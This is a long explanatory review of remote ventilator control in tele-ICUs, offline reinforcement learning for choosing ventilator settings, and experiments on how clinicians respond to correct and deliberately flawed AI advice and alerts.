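Hub staff generally cannot adjust a ventilator themselves. Engineers have worked on ways for them to operate it over a network, and on software trained on past patients' data to choose the settings. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from laboratories, simulations and stored records.

The settings are much the same in either case. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath. The usual lung-protective target is about 6 ml per kilogram of the weight predicted from the patient's height. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) keeps the lungs partly open between breaths. Staff also choose the breathing rate, the share of oxygen in the gas, and the mode, which determines whether the machine aims for a fixed volume or a fixed pressure. Breaths that are too large or too forceful injure the lungs, and too little support deprives the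 patient of oxygen.

### Operating a ventilator from elsewhere

Interest in remote control grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff had to put on protective clothing before entering a room to turn a dial. *Safety Considerations of Medical Device Remote Control in the Tele-Critical Care Context* (Zhang, 2024) describes some of the solutions. Nihon Kohden's NKV-550 ventilator had a second screen on a ten-metre cable. Engineers at Johns Hopkins mounted a robotic finger over a ventilator's touchscreen. Medtronic's Omnitool software copied the ventilator's screen to a computer and sent the user's presses back to the ventilator.

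Zhang uses the term "near-patient remote control" for a setup in which a therapist outside the door can look through the window and walk in. In far remote control, the operator may be in another city and cannot reach the patient or the machine, as in a tele-ICU hub.

Few published studies describe remote ventilator control in patients. *Novel Technology Deployed for Remote Ventilator Management by Respiratory Therapists* (2022) describes 17 patients with COVID-19 whose therapists used Omnitool over the hospital's own network between January and April 2021, for a median of ten days. The paper concludes that the technology is feasible but needs a simpler set-up. With only 17 patients and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the technology is safe. Mount Sinai in New York lists the paper in its research catalogue but marks it as externally published, so the work may have taken place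 at another hospital.

The most thoroughly tested far-control system is a prototype built by Nihon Kohden, the software company DocBox, and MD PnP, a Massachusetts General Hospital programme for connecting medical devices safely. The US Army funded it for places that have ventilators but nobody who knows how to use them. A therapist enters a new setting in a web portal. The command travels over the internet to a cloud server and then to a DocBox computer at the bedside, which sends it to an NKV-550 ventilator through an Ethernet cable. Measurements, pressure curves and alarms travel back by the same route. The bedside computer also synchronises the clocks, records events and controls access.

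### What the MD PnP tests found

In *Reliability and Safety Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, Zhang, Aroulmozhi and colleagues (2024) first tested how a ventilator responded to bad commands. They wrote their own control program, which sent commands too fast or requested settings, modes and values that the ventilator does not allow. The ventilator handled one command a second and ignored commands for invalid settings. But when the program requested an invalid mode, the ventilator switched to a default mode. Zhang's slides identify this as SPONT-APRV, which is meant mainly for patients who are making some effort to breathe, so a deeply sedated patient might get too little air.

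If a command exceeded the maximum for a setting, the ventilator used the maximum. In Zhang's example, a command for a tidal volume of 4,000 ml produced a setting of 3,000 ml, about seven times the usual target for someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg. A pressure limit would normally cut such a breath short, but it would still be safer to reject the command and keep the old setting. Zhang and colleagues say the automatic resets may need further safety evaluation.

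The team then degraded the network one property at a time, using a device that intercepted each packet of data. They measured how long commands took, whether the connection held and what the remote user saw. The system became unsafe when any of these limits was passed:

- a delay of 500 milliseconds
- variation in the delay of 100 milliseconds
- loss of 1% of the data
- bandwidth below 12 megabits per second
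- one wrong bit in a million

Beyond these limits, pressure curves froze, fell out of step with the ventilator or ran backwards, and the connection became unstable. Packets arriving in the wrong order did no harm. But a poor connection usually has several of these faults at once, so a link that barely meets every limit may still be unsafe. A geostationary satellite adds about a quarter of a second in each direction, which would use up much of the allowance for delay.

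In *Systematic Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, Zhang, Forti and colleagues report a usability test in which 15 respiratory therapists watched a three-minute training video and then controlled a ventilator on the other side of the United States. The therapists completed all 285 tasks without a dangerous error. If the tasks were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The network was working normally and there was no patient, so the therapists never had to interpret a frozen curve while a patient's oxygen was falling. This earlier report also states that the ventilator ignored invalid modes and out-of-range values, but the 2024 paper contradicts this. A hospital considering such a system would need to know how its version handles these inputs.

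*Demonstration of Remote Control of Critical Care Ventilators* (2023) extended the approach to a second make of ventilator, with one set of controls for both. That could help a hub whose hospitals own different machines. Network delays sometimes disrupted the curves here too.

### How remote control can go wrong

If a command is delayed, an intensivist who raises the oxygen and sees no change may press again. The repeat is harmless if the system sends "set oxygen to 60%", but if it sends "raise oxygen by 10 points", the oxygen rises by 20 points instead of the intended 10. Systems that transmit screen presses have another weakness, because the ventilator's screen may have changed by the time the press arrives.

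*Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* (2022) reports a delay of three to eight seconds for an earlier MD PnP prototype that controlled an infusion pump, and calls it generally acceptable. A few seconds matter little for a drug infusion, which usually runs for hours, but they could matter more for a patient on a ventilator, who may take two breaths in that time.

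Two people can also adjust the same ventilator without knowing about each other. Suppose a hub intensivist sees low oxygen and raises the PEEP. A therapist at the bedside then sees the blood pressure fall, which high PEEP can cause, and lowers the PEEP. Each finds the setting changed and may "correct" it. *Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* therefore calls for a fixed order of priority, such as local control always overriding remote control, and a clear display of who is in charge. On the NKV-550 with a cabled second screen, each screen disables the other while in use.

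Local control should take priority over the hub's, even though the hub will often have more expertise. Someone in the room can see that the chest has stopped rising, reconnect a tube, clear a blocked airway or ventilate the patient by hand. The ventilator's panel also works when the network is down. The bedside team should be able to take control with a single action, and the hub should get a message when they do, because an intensivist who doesn't know about the override may misread what follows.

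Zhang notes that during the pandemic, staff in the corridor could not hear alarms inside closed rooms. Staff at a remote hub hear only the alarms the system forwards. The DocBox application shows ventilator alarms, but if the connection drops, hub staff cannot tell a patient in trouble from one with no alarms. A lost connection must therefore set off its own alarm at the hub, and the ventilator must keep sounding its alarms in the room.

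Old data on a display is harder to notice than missing data. Zhang, Forti and colleagues argue that a remote user would notice a degraded display. That is plausible for a frozen pressure curve, but a stable patient's oxygen saturation may stay at 95% for minutes, so an old reading looks the same as a new one. The display needs to show the age of each value and remove values that are too old to act on. A camera helps, provided its picture isn't also delayed.

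Intrusion is another risk, because an attacker can try a stolen password on a portal that works from anywhere on the internet. The system has to verify both the user and the application, and the hospital needs a way to shut out remote users without stopping the ventilator. Zhang also lists more ordinary errors, such as linking the control screen to the wrong patient. Some mode changes require different tubing, so nobody should be able to make them remotely.

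When the remote link fails, the ventilator should carry on with the last settings it confirmed, under local control and with its alarms active. Stopping would be disastrous, and switching to factory defaults could be nearly as bad for a patient whose lungs need unusual settings. The ventilator should discard any commands still in transit, because an order to raise the pressure may be wrong ten minutes later. Temporary measures, such as a brief period at high pressure to reopen the lungs, need a time limit that the ventilator itself enforces. After reconnection, the remote user should have to review the current settings and request control again.

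### INTEGRARE monitors but does not control

The Brazilian platform INTEGRARE avoids most of these hazards because it only transmits information. *Tele-ICU platform model* (Cavalcante, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in three ICUs with 30 beds and 361 patients between June 2021 and December 2022. The platform collected data from monitors and ventilators about once a second and aligned readings from different devices to within five seconds. A specialist could see the shape of individual breaths, which the five-minute medians used at some older hubs would have hidden.

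The developers had to decode a separate communication protocol for each make of device. Specialists in São Paulo then discussed patients with the bedside teams by video. Cavalcante and colleagues planned two sessions a week of up to an hour each, but the median was 3 hours 39 minutes per ICU per week. They report that teams often identified and corrected poor coordination between patient and ventilator during the calls. The study had no comparison group, so the effect on patients is unknown, but it suggests that a hospital with competent bedside staff can get much of a specialist's help without giving the specialist control of the ventilator.

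### Learning settings from past patients

A remote operator still has to choose the ventilator settings. Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of such decisions.

The state is a summary of the patient at one moment, for example an oxygen saturation of 88%, a low blood pressure and an age of 70. An action is a choice of settings, such as a PEEP of 8, 50% oxygen and a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, perhaps +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every state.

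Many of these programs use Q-learning. They estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and update it after each recorded step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, η sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. Suppose the current estimate for raising the PEEP is 20, the immediate reward is 0, and the best action in the patient's next state has an estimate of 60. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the estimate for raising the PEEP rises to about 24. Over many patients, survival or death gradually changes the estimates for decisions made days earlier.

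Researchers train the software with offline reinforcement learning, in which it learns only from stored records of clinicians' decisions. It would be unethical to let it experiment on ICU patients by trying actions and seeing what happens, as it could in a game.

VentAI was an early example. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) reports training it on the MIMIC-III records from Boston, which included 11,943 periods of ventilation. Every four hours, for up to three days, the software used 44 measurements to sort the patient into one of 650 states. It then chose among seven ranges each for tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen, giving 343 possible actions. Its estimated return was 83.3, compared with 51.1 for the clinicians, and 84.1 on records from other American hospitals.

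These returns are not survival rates. If they were plain averages of +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death, 8% of patients would die under VentAI and 24% under the clinicians, but only 15.8% of the Boston patients died within 90 days. Peine and colleagues warn against reading an exact mortality risk from the return. Their two example patients both died, so the clinicians scored −100 for each. The paper credits VentAI with +96 and +98 for the same patients, although nobody treated them with its settings.

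VentAI chose tidal volumes of 5–7.5 ml/kg, which fit current guidelines, about three times as often as the clinicians did. But the Boston records end in 2012, and Peine and colleagues expect a smaller difference from modern practice. Part of VentAI's advantage may come from being compared with older practice.

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) replaced VentAI's table of states with a neural network. Their program, DeepVent, can distinguish between patients whom VentAI would group together. They also added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the records rarely contain. A similar program without the penalty produced estimates above 1, the highest possible score, and often recommended tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg. DeepVent scored 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the clinicians.

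It also received small rewards along the way for improvement on APACHE II, a score that rises as patients get sicker. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign and would reward deterioration. This is presumably a misprint, but the same error in the code would train the software toward the wrong goal.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

All these scores come from off-policy evaluation, which uses patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would have fared under another. This is difficult because each record shows the result of only one choice. If a doctor set the PEEP at 5, nobody knows what would have happened at 10.

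One method, importance sampling, looks for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each patient receives a weight:

weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the clinicians' policy)

If the new policy always picks a single action, one mismatch with the clinicians' choices reduces a patient's weight to zero. Three days of four-hour steps contain 18 decisions. If the policy agrees with the clinicians 80% of the time, and agreement at one step is independent of the next, 1.8% of patients match at all 18. That would be about 44 of the 2,443 ventilation periods in VentAI's test set. At 50% agreement, probably none would match.

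Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, evaluated a policy for treating sepsis on 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 of them had any weight in the result. Those patients were unusual, staying fewer than four time steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. One version of the evaluation method ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above all other policies. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for treatment, and most of them survived.

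Newer studies have the same problem. They often report an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which concerns drugs for stroke, it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that rested on the equivalent of 3.33 out of 2,531 ICU admissions, too few for a reliable estimate.

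Fitted Q-evaluation, which Kondrup and colleagues used, avoids discarding patients by training a model on all the records to predict the total reward if the new policy made the decisions. Where the records contain few similar decisions, the model has to extrapolate, and there is little data to correct an overestimate. The learning program looks for the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to select those whose values are overestimated. A policy can therefore score well because the records contain little evidence against it.

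Gottesman and colleagues found that the software recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Many of these patients had died, and nearly all had received aggressive treatment, so the software had almost no examples of such patients without treatment. A doctor would see at once that the recommendation was wrong, but a PEEP setting that was off by a few cmH2O would be much harder to spot.

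Missing information causes a different bias, which data from more patients would not remove. Doctors may choose a high PEEP because an X-ray shows badly collapsed lungs. VentAI had no X-rays, so it could not fully separate the effects of the PEEP from those of the disease that prompted it.

### IntelliLung and other recent work

IntelliLung, an EU-funded project, tries to address several of these problems. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (*IntelliLung*, 2025) trained policies on data from 12,572 patients in American and European databases. The policies use 26 variables, updated hourly, to choose six ventilator settings, including the mode. One version is limited to the 1,870 combinations of settings that occur in the records, out of 26,880 possible combinations.

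The reward also changed, because survival depends on much besides the ventilator. The policies earn points for keeping values such as blood pH in a safe range and for ventilator-free days. Trials usually give zero ventilator-free days to anyone who dies within the period. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between coming off the ventilator and death, so a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15. This gives the software more to learn from, but the results can't be compared with those of trials that use the usual definition.

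They also measured how closely each policy's decisions resembled those in the records. In both columns, a number nearer to zero is better.

| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not applicable |
| HybridIQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| FactoredCQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The policy with the highest estimated value differed most from what clinicians had done, so its score is the least trustworthy. Yousuf and colleagues reasonably favour HybridIQL, which has a lower estimated value but stays close to clinicians' recorded decisions.

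Yousuf and colleagues found that a policy can have nearly the same overall spread of tidal volumes as clinicians while giving them to different patients. A small breath may suit one patient and leave another with dangerously little oxygen. This finding weakens a common argument for safety, which is that a policy's recommended settings mostly fall within normal ranges, as Kondrup and colleagues showed for DeepVent's tidal volumes.

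Simulation can test a policy without relying on matching records. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated to real patients in Aachen. DeepVent's method scored higher than the clinicians on stored records, 0.79 to 0.46, but the clinicians' policy did better in the simulated patients. It met the limits for oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure in 44% of cases, compared with 35% for DeepVent's method.

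The team's own policy did best on both tests, with 0.87 on the records and 48% in simulation. That percentage corresponds to 47 of the 98 simulated patients, compared with 43 for the clinicians. The simulation results depend on how accurate the simulator's equations are, and every policy missed at least one limit in more than half the cases. Still, the reversal for DeepVent is strong evidence that a high off-policy score can be misleading.

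Other groups have tried to make the software recognise unfamiliar patients. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) adds an uncertainty measure to the recommendations. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes work that builds clinical guidelines into the reward and the safety limits. Both ideas could help a hub intensivist decide when to ignore the advice, but neither shows how a patient would respond to it.

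No published trial appears to have let a policy learned in this way control a patient's ventilator. Commercial closed-loop ventilators generally follow rules and physiological equations written by engineers. Yu and colleagues cite a review that found all reinforcement learning for critically ill patients still relied on retrospective evaluation.

IntelliLung has at least reached working ICUs. The lead site had begun recruiting by August 2025, according to the European Union's project report on CORDIS, *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*. The study aims to enrol 530 patients at five sites by the end of 2027, according to BiotechHunter's copy of its registry entry, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*. The software only advises, and in *IntelliLung*, Huhle, Koch and colleagues describe a screen on which staff accept or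 reject each suggestion.

The study is observational. According to Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, it mainly examines how well the staff's settings match the software's recommendations. Close agreement would make the software look less dangerous but would also mean it had little to add. Where the two disagree, the study can identify the patients whose treatment the software would have changed, but only a trial that assigns patients to one approach or the other can show which settings were better.

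## Experiments on how clinicians use AI advice and alerts

Stored records can show how often software gives bad advice, but not whether a doctor would act on it. To test this, researchers give clinicians a case with machine advice of known quality and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who had better advice or none. Automation bias takes two forms, errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). Nearly all the experiments measured errors of commission, and none took place in a tele-ICU.

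The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist there, and published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

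Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. On those figures, the clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about one in five patients had received a biased prediction.

ICUs routinely treat respiratory failure, and a screen with notes and an X-ray is close to what a hub intensivist sees. But most participants were ward clinicians, and unlike a hub intensivist, they could not turn on a camera or ask a nurse how the patient looked.

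Intensive care doctors also respond to machine advice when choosing drug doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 ICU doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. For each case, the doctor set an hourly rate of fluid and of vasopressor. In some cases they had no help, and in others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from an AI system called the AI Clinician, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. The AI Clinician was trained on the same Boston records as VentAI.

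When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed from unaided ones by an average of 90 ml an hour, or about two litres if the rate stayed the same for a day. When they saw other doctors' doses instead, the difference was 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. The experiment measured the advice's influence on doctors rather than their errors, because nobody knows the correct dose in most such cases. The results also give little support to the idea that software will make treatment more uniform, since doctors' doses became more alike when the advice was lower than their usual practice but more varied when it was higher.

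### Unsafe doses in a simulated ICU

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a working ICU. In a room with a mannequin, a live monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher, 38 ICU doctors in London each worked through six sepsis cases. In each case, the doctor examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then change the doses. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe. At the end of each case, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, which is roughly the task of someone supervising a closed-loop system.

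Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes cases where doctors did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, which assumes that the senior doctor would have caught the mistake. Doctors also asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, so some of the later requests probably had little to do with the AI. In a tele-ICU, the senior opinion might come from the hub, where the intensivist may be looking at the same recommendation.

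Stopping 29% of safe advice may do little harm, since the doctor then chooses the dose, but it would remove much of any benefit the software had. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, then in every 1,000 recommendations these doctors would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones.

The 83% is probably too high for subtler mistakes. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have made them easier to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the errors were harder to see. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40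 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Although mammography is very different from intensive care, a slightly wrong ventilator recommendation or a misread X-ray is more like a wrong mammogram category than a dose that is far too high.

### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

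Doctors can change advice as well as accept or reject it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians and six difficult sepsis vignettes based on real patients.

The advice came from a real model, which the team had first tested by importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. The model scored better than the clinicians overall, but not for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, who are the patients doctors are most likely to want help with.

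In the experiment, doctors chose among 14 to 16 four-hour plans that combined fluids or diuretics with vasopressors. Five experienced intensivists had rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each doctor saw one format of advice and made one decision without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed it |
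|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors shown a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, and better than doctors shown options to avoid. They also did better than unaided doctors, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the advice helped.

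Some doctors followed the software's advice too readily. They chose the recommended plan in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for unaided doctors, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many moved to a neighbouring plan. If the software recommended a large volume of fluid and no vasopressor, for example, a doctor might give the fluid and add one vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. One doctor reported thinking longer because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

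The less prescriptive formats did not protect doctors' own reasoning, contrary to the team's expectation. When the software wrongly listed a good treatment among those to avoid, doctors chose that treatment in 4% of decisions, compared with 16% without AI. Several doctors who saw a set of options were frustrated that the options contradicted each other.

This study is the best available evidence on how intensivists use an imperfect treatment recommendation, but it covers only hard cases, and the participants were mainly academics willing to join a study about AI. They also did not have to carry out their plans, whereas a hub intensivist who adapts a recommendation has to explain the change to the bedside team.

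### Planted errors in chatbot advice

Large language models such as ChatGPT give advice in fluent prose, which might make their mistakes more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a randomised trial of this, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions.

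The doctors with error-free suggestions scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups had good advice in three of the six vignettes, so if the whole loss came from the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

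Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The vignettes were not about intensive care. A hub intensivist who asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient does something similar, but can usually check the answer against live data.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations are supposed to let a clinician see when the software has reached its conclusion for a bad reason. In the University of Michigan experiment, half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of the model's prediction. With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with explanations than without. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher, so explanations may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The problem, according to Jabbour, is that the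 clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating".

Other experiments also found that explanations added little to the effect of AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an image explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the explained recommendation shifted fluid doses by 85 ml an hour, slightly less than the unexplained one. Some of the doctors thought the measurements listed in the explanation made no physiological sense.

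Part of the reason may be that doctors don't examine explanations more closely when the AI's recommendation is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors in the London simulation, where the screen showed four kinds of explanation at once. The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself, and the doctors didn't check the chart or monitor more often. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

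Doctors' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted how they used them. In the dosing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the simulation, the ratings did not correlate with how often doctors looked at the explanations. A hospital that surveys its staff will therefore learn whether they like the explanations, but probably not whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

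### Training, warnings and deciding first

In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether training reduced the effect. Clinical experience seems to help with some tasks, including reading mammograms, but the dosing experiment found no clear link between experience and following the AI. In the London simulation, junior doctors partly made up for their inexperience by asking for help, which they did in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

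Warnings attached to individual recommendations look more promising. In a follow-up by the same Pakistani group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six vignettes. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other language models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

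The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The errors were also easier for the light to detect than they would be in practice, because a person had planted them. When a model makes an error on its own, other models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light may then show green.

Another proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's, but the evidence on this conflicts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment on skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care doctors. Doctors remained accurate even when the AI gave wrong advice with a persuasive explanation, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first.

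Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found a slight advantage for the opposite order, consulting the AI first. They randomised 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after writing down their own assessment. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

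The two results are consistent if we account for the quality of the advice. GPT-4 alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both), compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so deferring to it was mostly a good idea. Where software is often wrong, deference is more harmful and an independent judgement is worth the extra time. Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI's, although its instructions were to analyse the case independently first. If staff are to decide first, the software should not receive their answer until it has produced its own.

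Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice does not stop every unsafe recommendation. In the London simulation, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's, but they still failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations. Deciding first is also hard to apply to alerts, because a hub nurse often opens a chart only after the alert arrives. It is easier to enforce for treatment recommendations, which the software can hide until the intensivist has entered a plan.

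### When the software stays silent

In all these experiments, the software produced an output that the clinician could examine and disagree with. In errors of omission, clinicians fail to act because the software has not alerted them, so they have no output to question. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, gives the example of an inexperienced nurse who sees a patient getting slightly worse but delays reporting it because the system has flagged nothing. The example is plausible, but the editorial has no data on how often this happens.

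A few experiments come close to testing omissions by the AI. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a study of 22 doctors in Japan, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the correct one in half of the vignettes. A doctor who trusted the list to be complete would miss the correct diagnosis. This differs from an empty alert queue, though, because the doctors still had ten wrong suggestions to question.

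*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* examined reassurance more directly. Doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays, said whether each showed a collapsed lung, and then saw the AI's annotation. Among other answers, they could report that the AI had made them drop a plan for a CT scan. In the study, AI changed which patients would get a scan more than it reduced the number of scans. The important cases for safety are those in which the AI misses a subtle collapse and the doctor then cancels the scan that would have found it.

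An experiment could give tele-ICU hub nurses a list of simulated patients in which one who is deteriorating has a low risk score. It would compare how long they take to open that patient's chart with how long it takes nurses whose list has no scores. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Delay in checking a deteriorating patient with a low score therefore has the least experimental evidence, although it seems to be the error a risk list is most likely to cause at a hub.

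### Pagers, record systems and smartphones

Two experiments at Mayo Clinic hospitals compared ways of delivering sepsis alerts to staff in ordinary ICUs. Both had practical problems that were more informative than the comparisons.

*Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison et al., 2017) reports a two-week study of 12 clinicians in a medical ICU in Rochester, Minnesota. Real alerts appeared as a yellow icon in the record system, while simulated alerts arrived as text pages, with no more than three per shift. The clinicians had agreed to acknowledge both kinds by email.

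Staff acknowledged 80 of the 156 pages (51%), after a median of two minutes, and 5 of the 148 icons (3%), after a median of more than four and a half hours. A large difference is not surprising, because a page interrupts people and they see an icon only if they look at the screen. Its size is hard to interpret because the pages were part of the experiment and the icons were part of normal work. Staff may have seen many of the icons and treated the patients without sending an email. Even so, volunteers who knew that researchers were timing them left almost half of the pages unanswered.

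The second experiment, *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (2016), used only real alerts. In a 54-bed ICU in Jacksonville, Florida, a program randomly sent each alert to a clinician's pager, the record system or a personal smartphone or tablet. The researchers planned for 240 alerts but stopped after 48 because none of the 22 meant for smartphones and tablets arrived. An earlier pilot had worked, but this time the program did not detect the hospital's app on any of the devices, most likely because staff had not opened it at the start of the shift.

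The system rerouted those 22 alerts to pagers, so clinicians still received them. The median time to acknowledgement was 102 minutes by pager and 170 minutes in the record system, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). These times are probably a poor measure of when staff noticed the alert, since acknowledging it meant logging in to the record. Among patients who received the full set of recommended early sepsis treatments, staff acknowledged 40% of the alerts only after finishing the treatment.

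The gap between two minutes in Rochester and 102 minutes in Jacksonville therefore reflects both how quickly people responded and what counted as an acknowledgement. A hub that measures response times needs to record separately when a message arrived, when somebody opened it and when treatment began. An icon may also work better at a hub, where the staff's job is to watch the screen, than at the bedside, but neither experiment included hub staff.

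### Tired staff, many patients and a colleague who disagrees

Doctors in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 18 minutes to finish the study, and 106 seconds per decision. At that pace, one doctor would need almost four and a half hours to make one decision for each of the 150 patients on a hub's list, even without taking any calls. Participants in the London simulation saw one patient at a time and had no time pressure. Neither experiment can show how carefully clinicians read recommendations during a night shift.

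Short experiments also do not show how trust changes with use. Researchers usually make between a quarter and a half of the advice wrong, to collect enough errors from a few cases. A good treatment recommender would make dangerous errors much less often, and staff who had seen hundreds of sensible recommendations might stop checking. When alerts are false as often as CLEWICU's are, the greater danger is that staff learn to dismiss the true ones.

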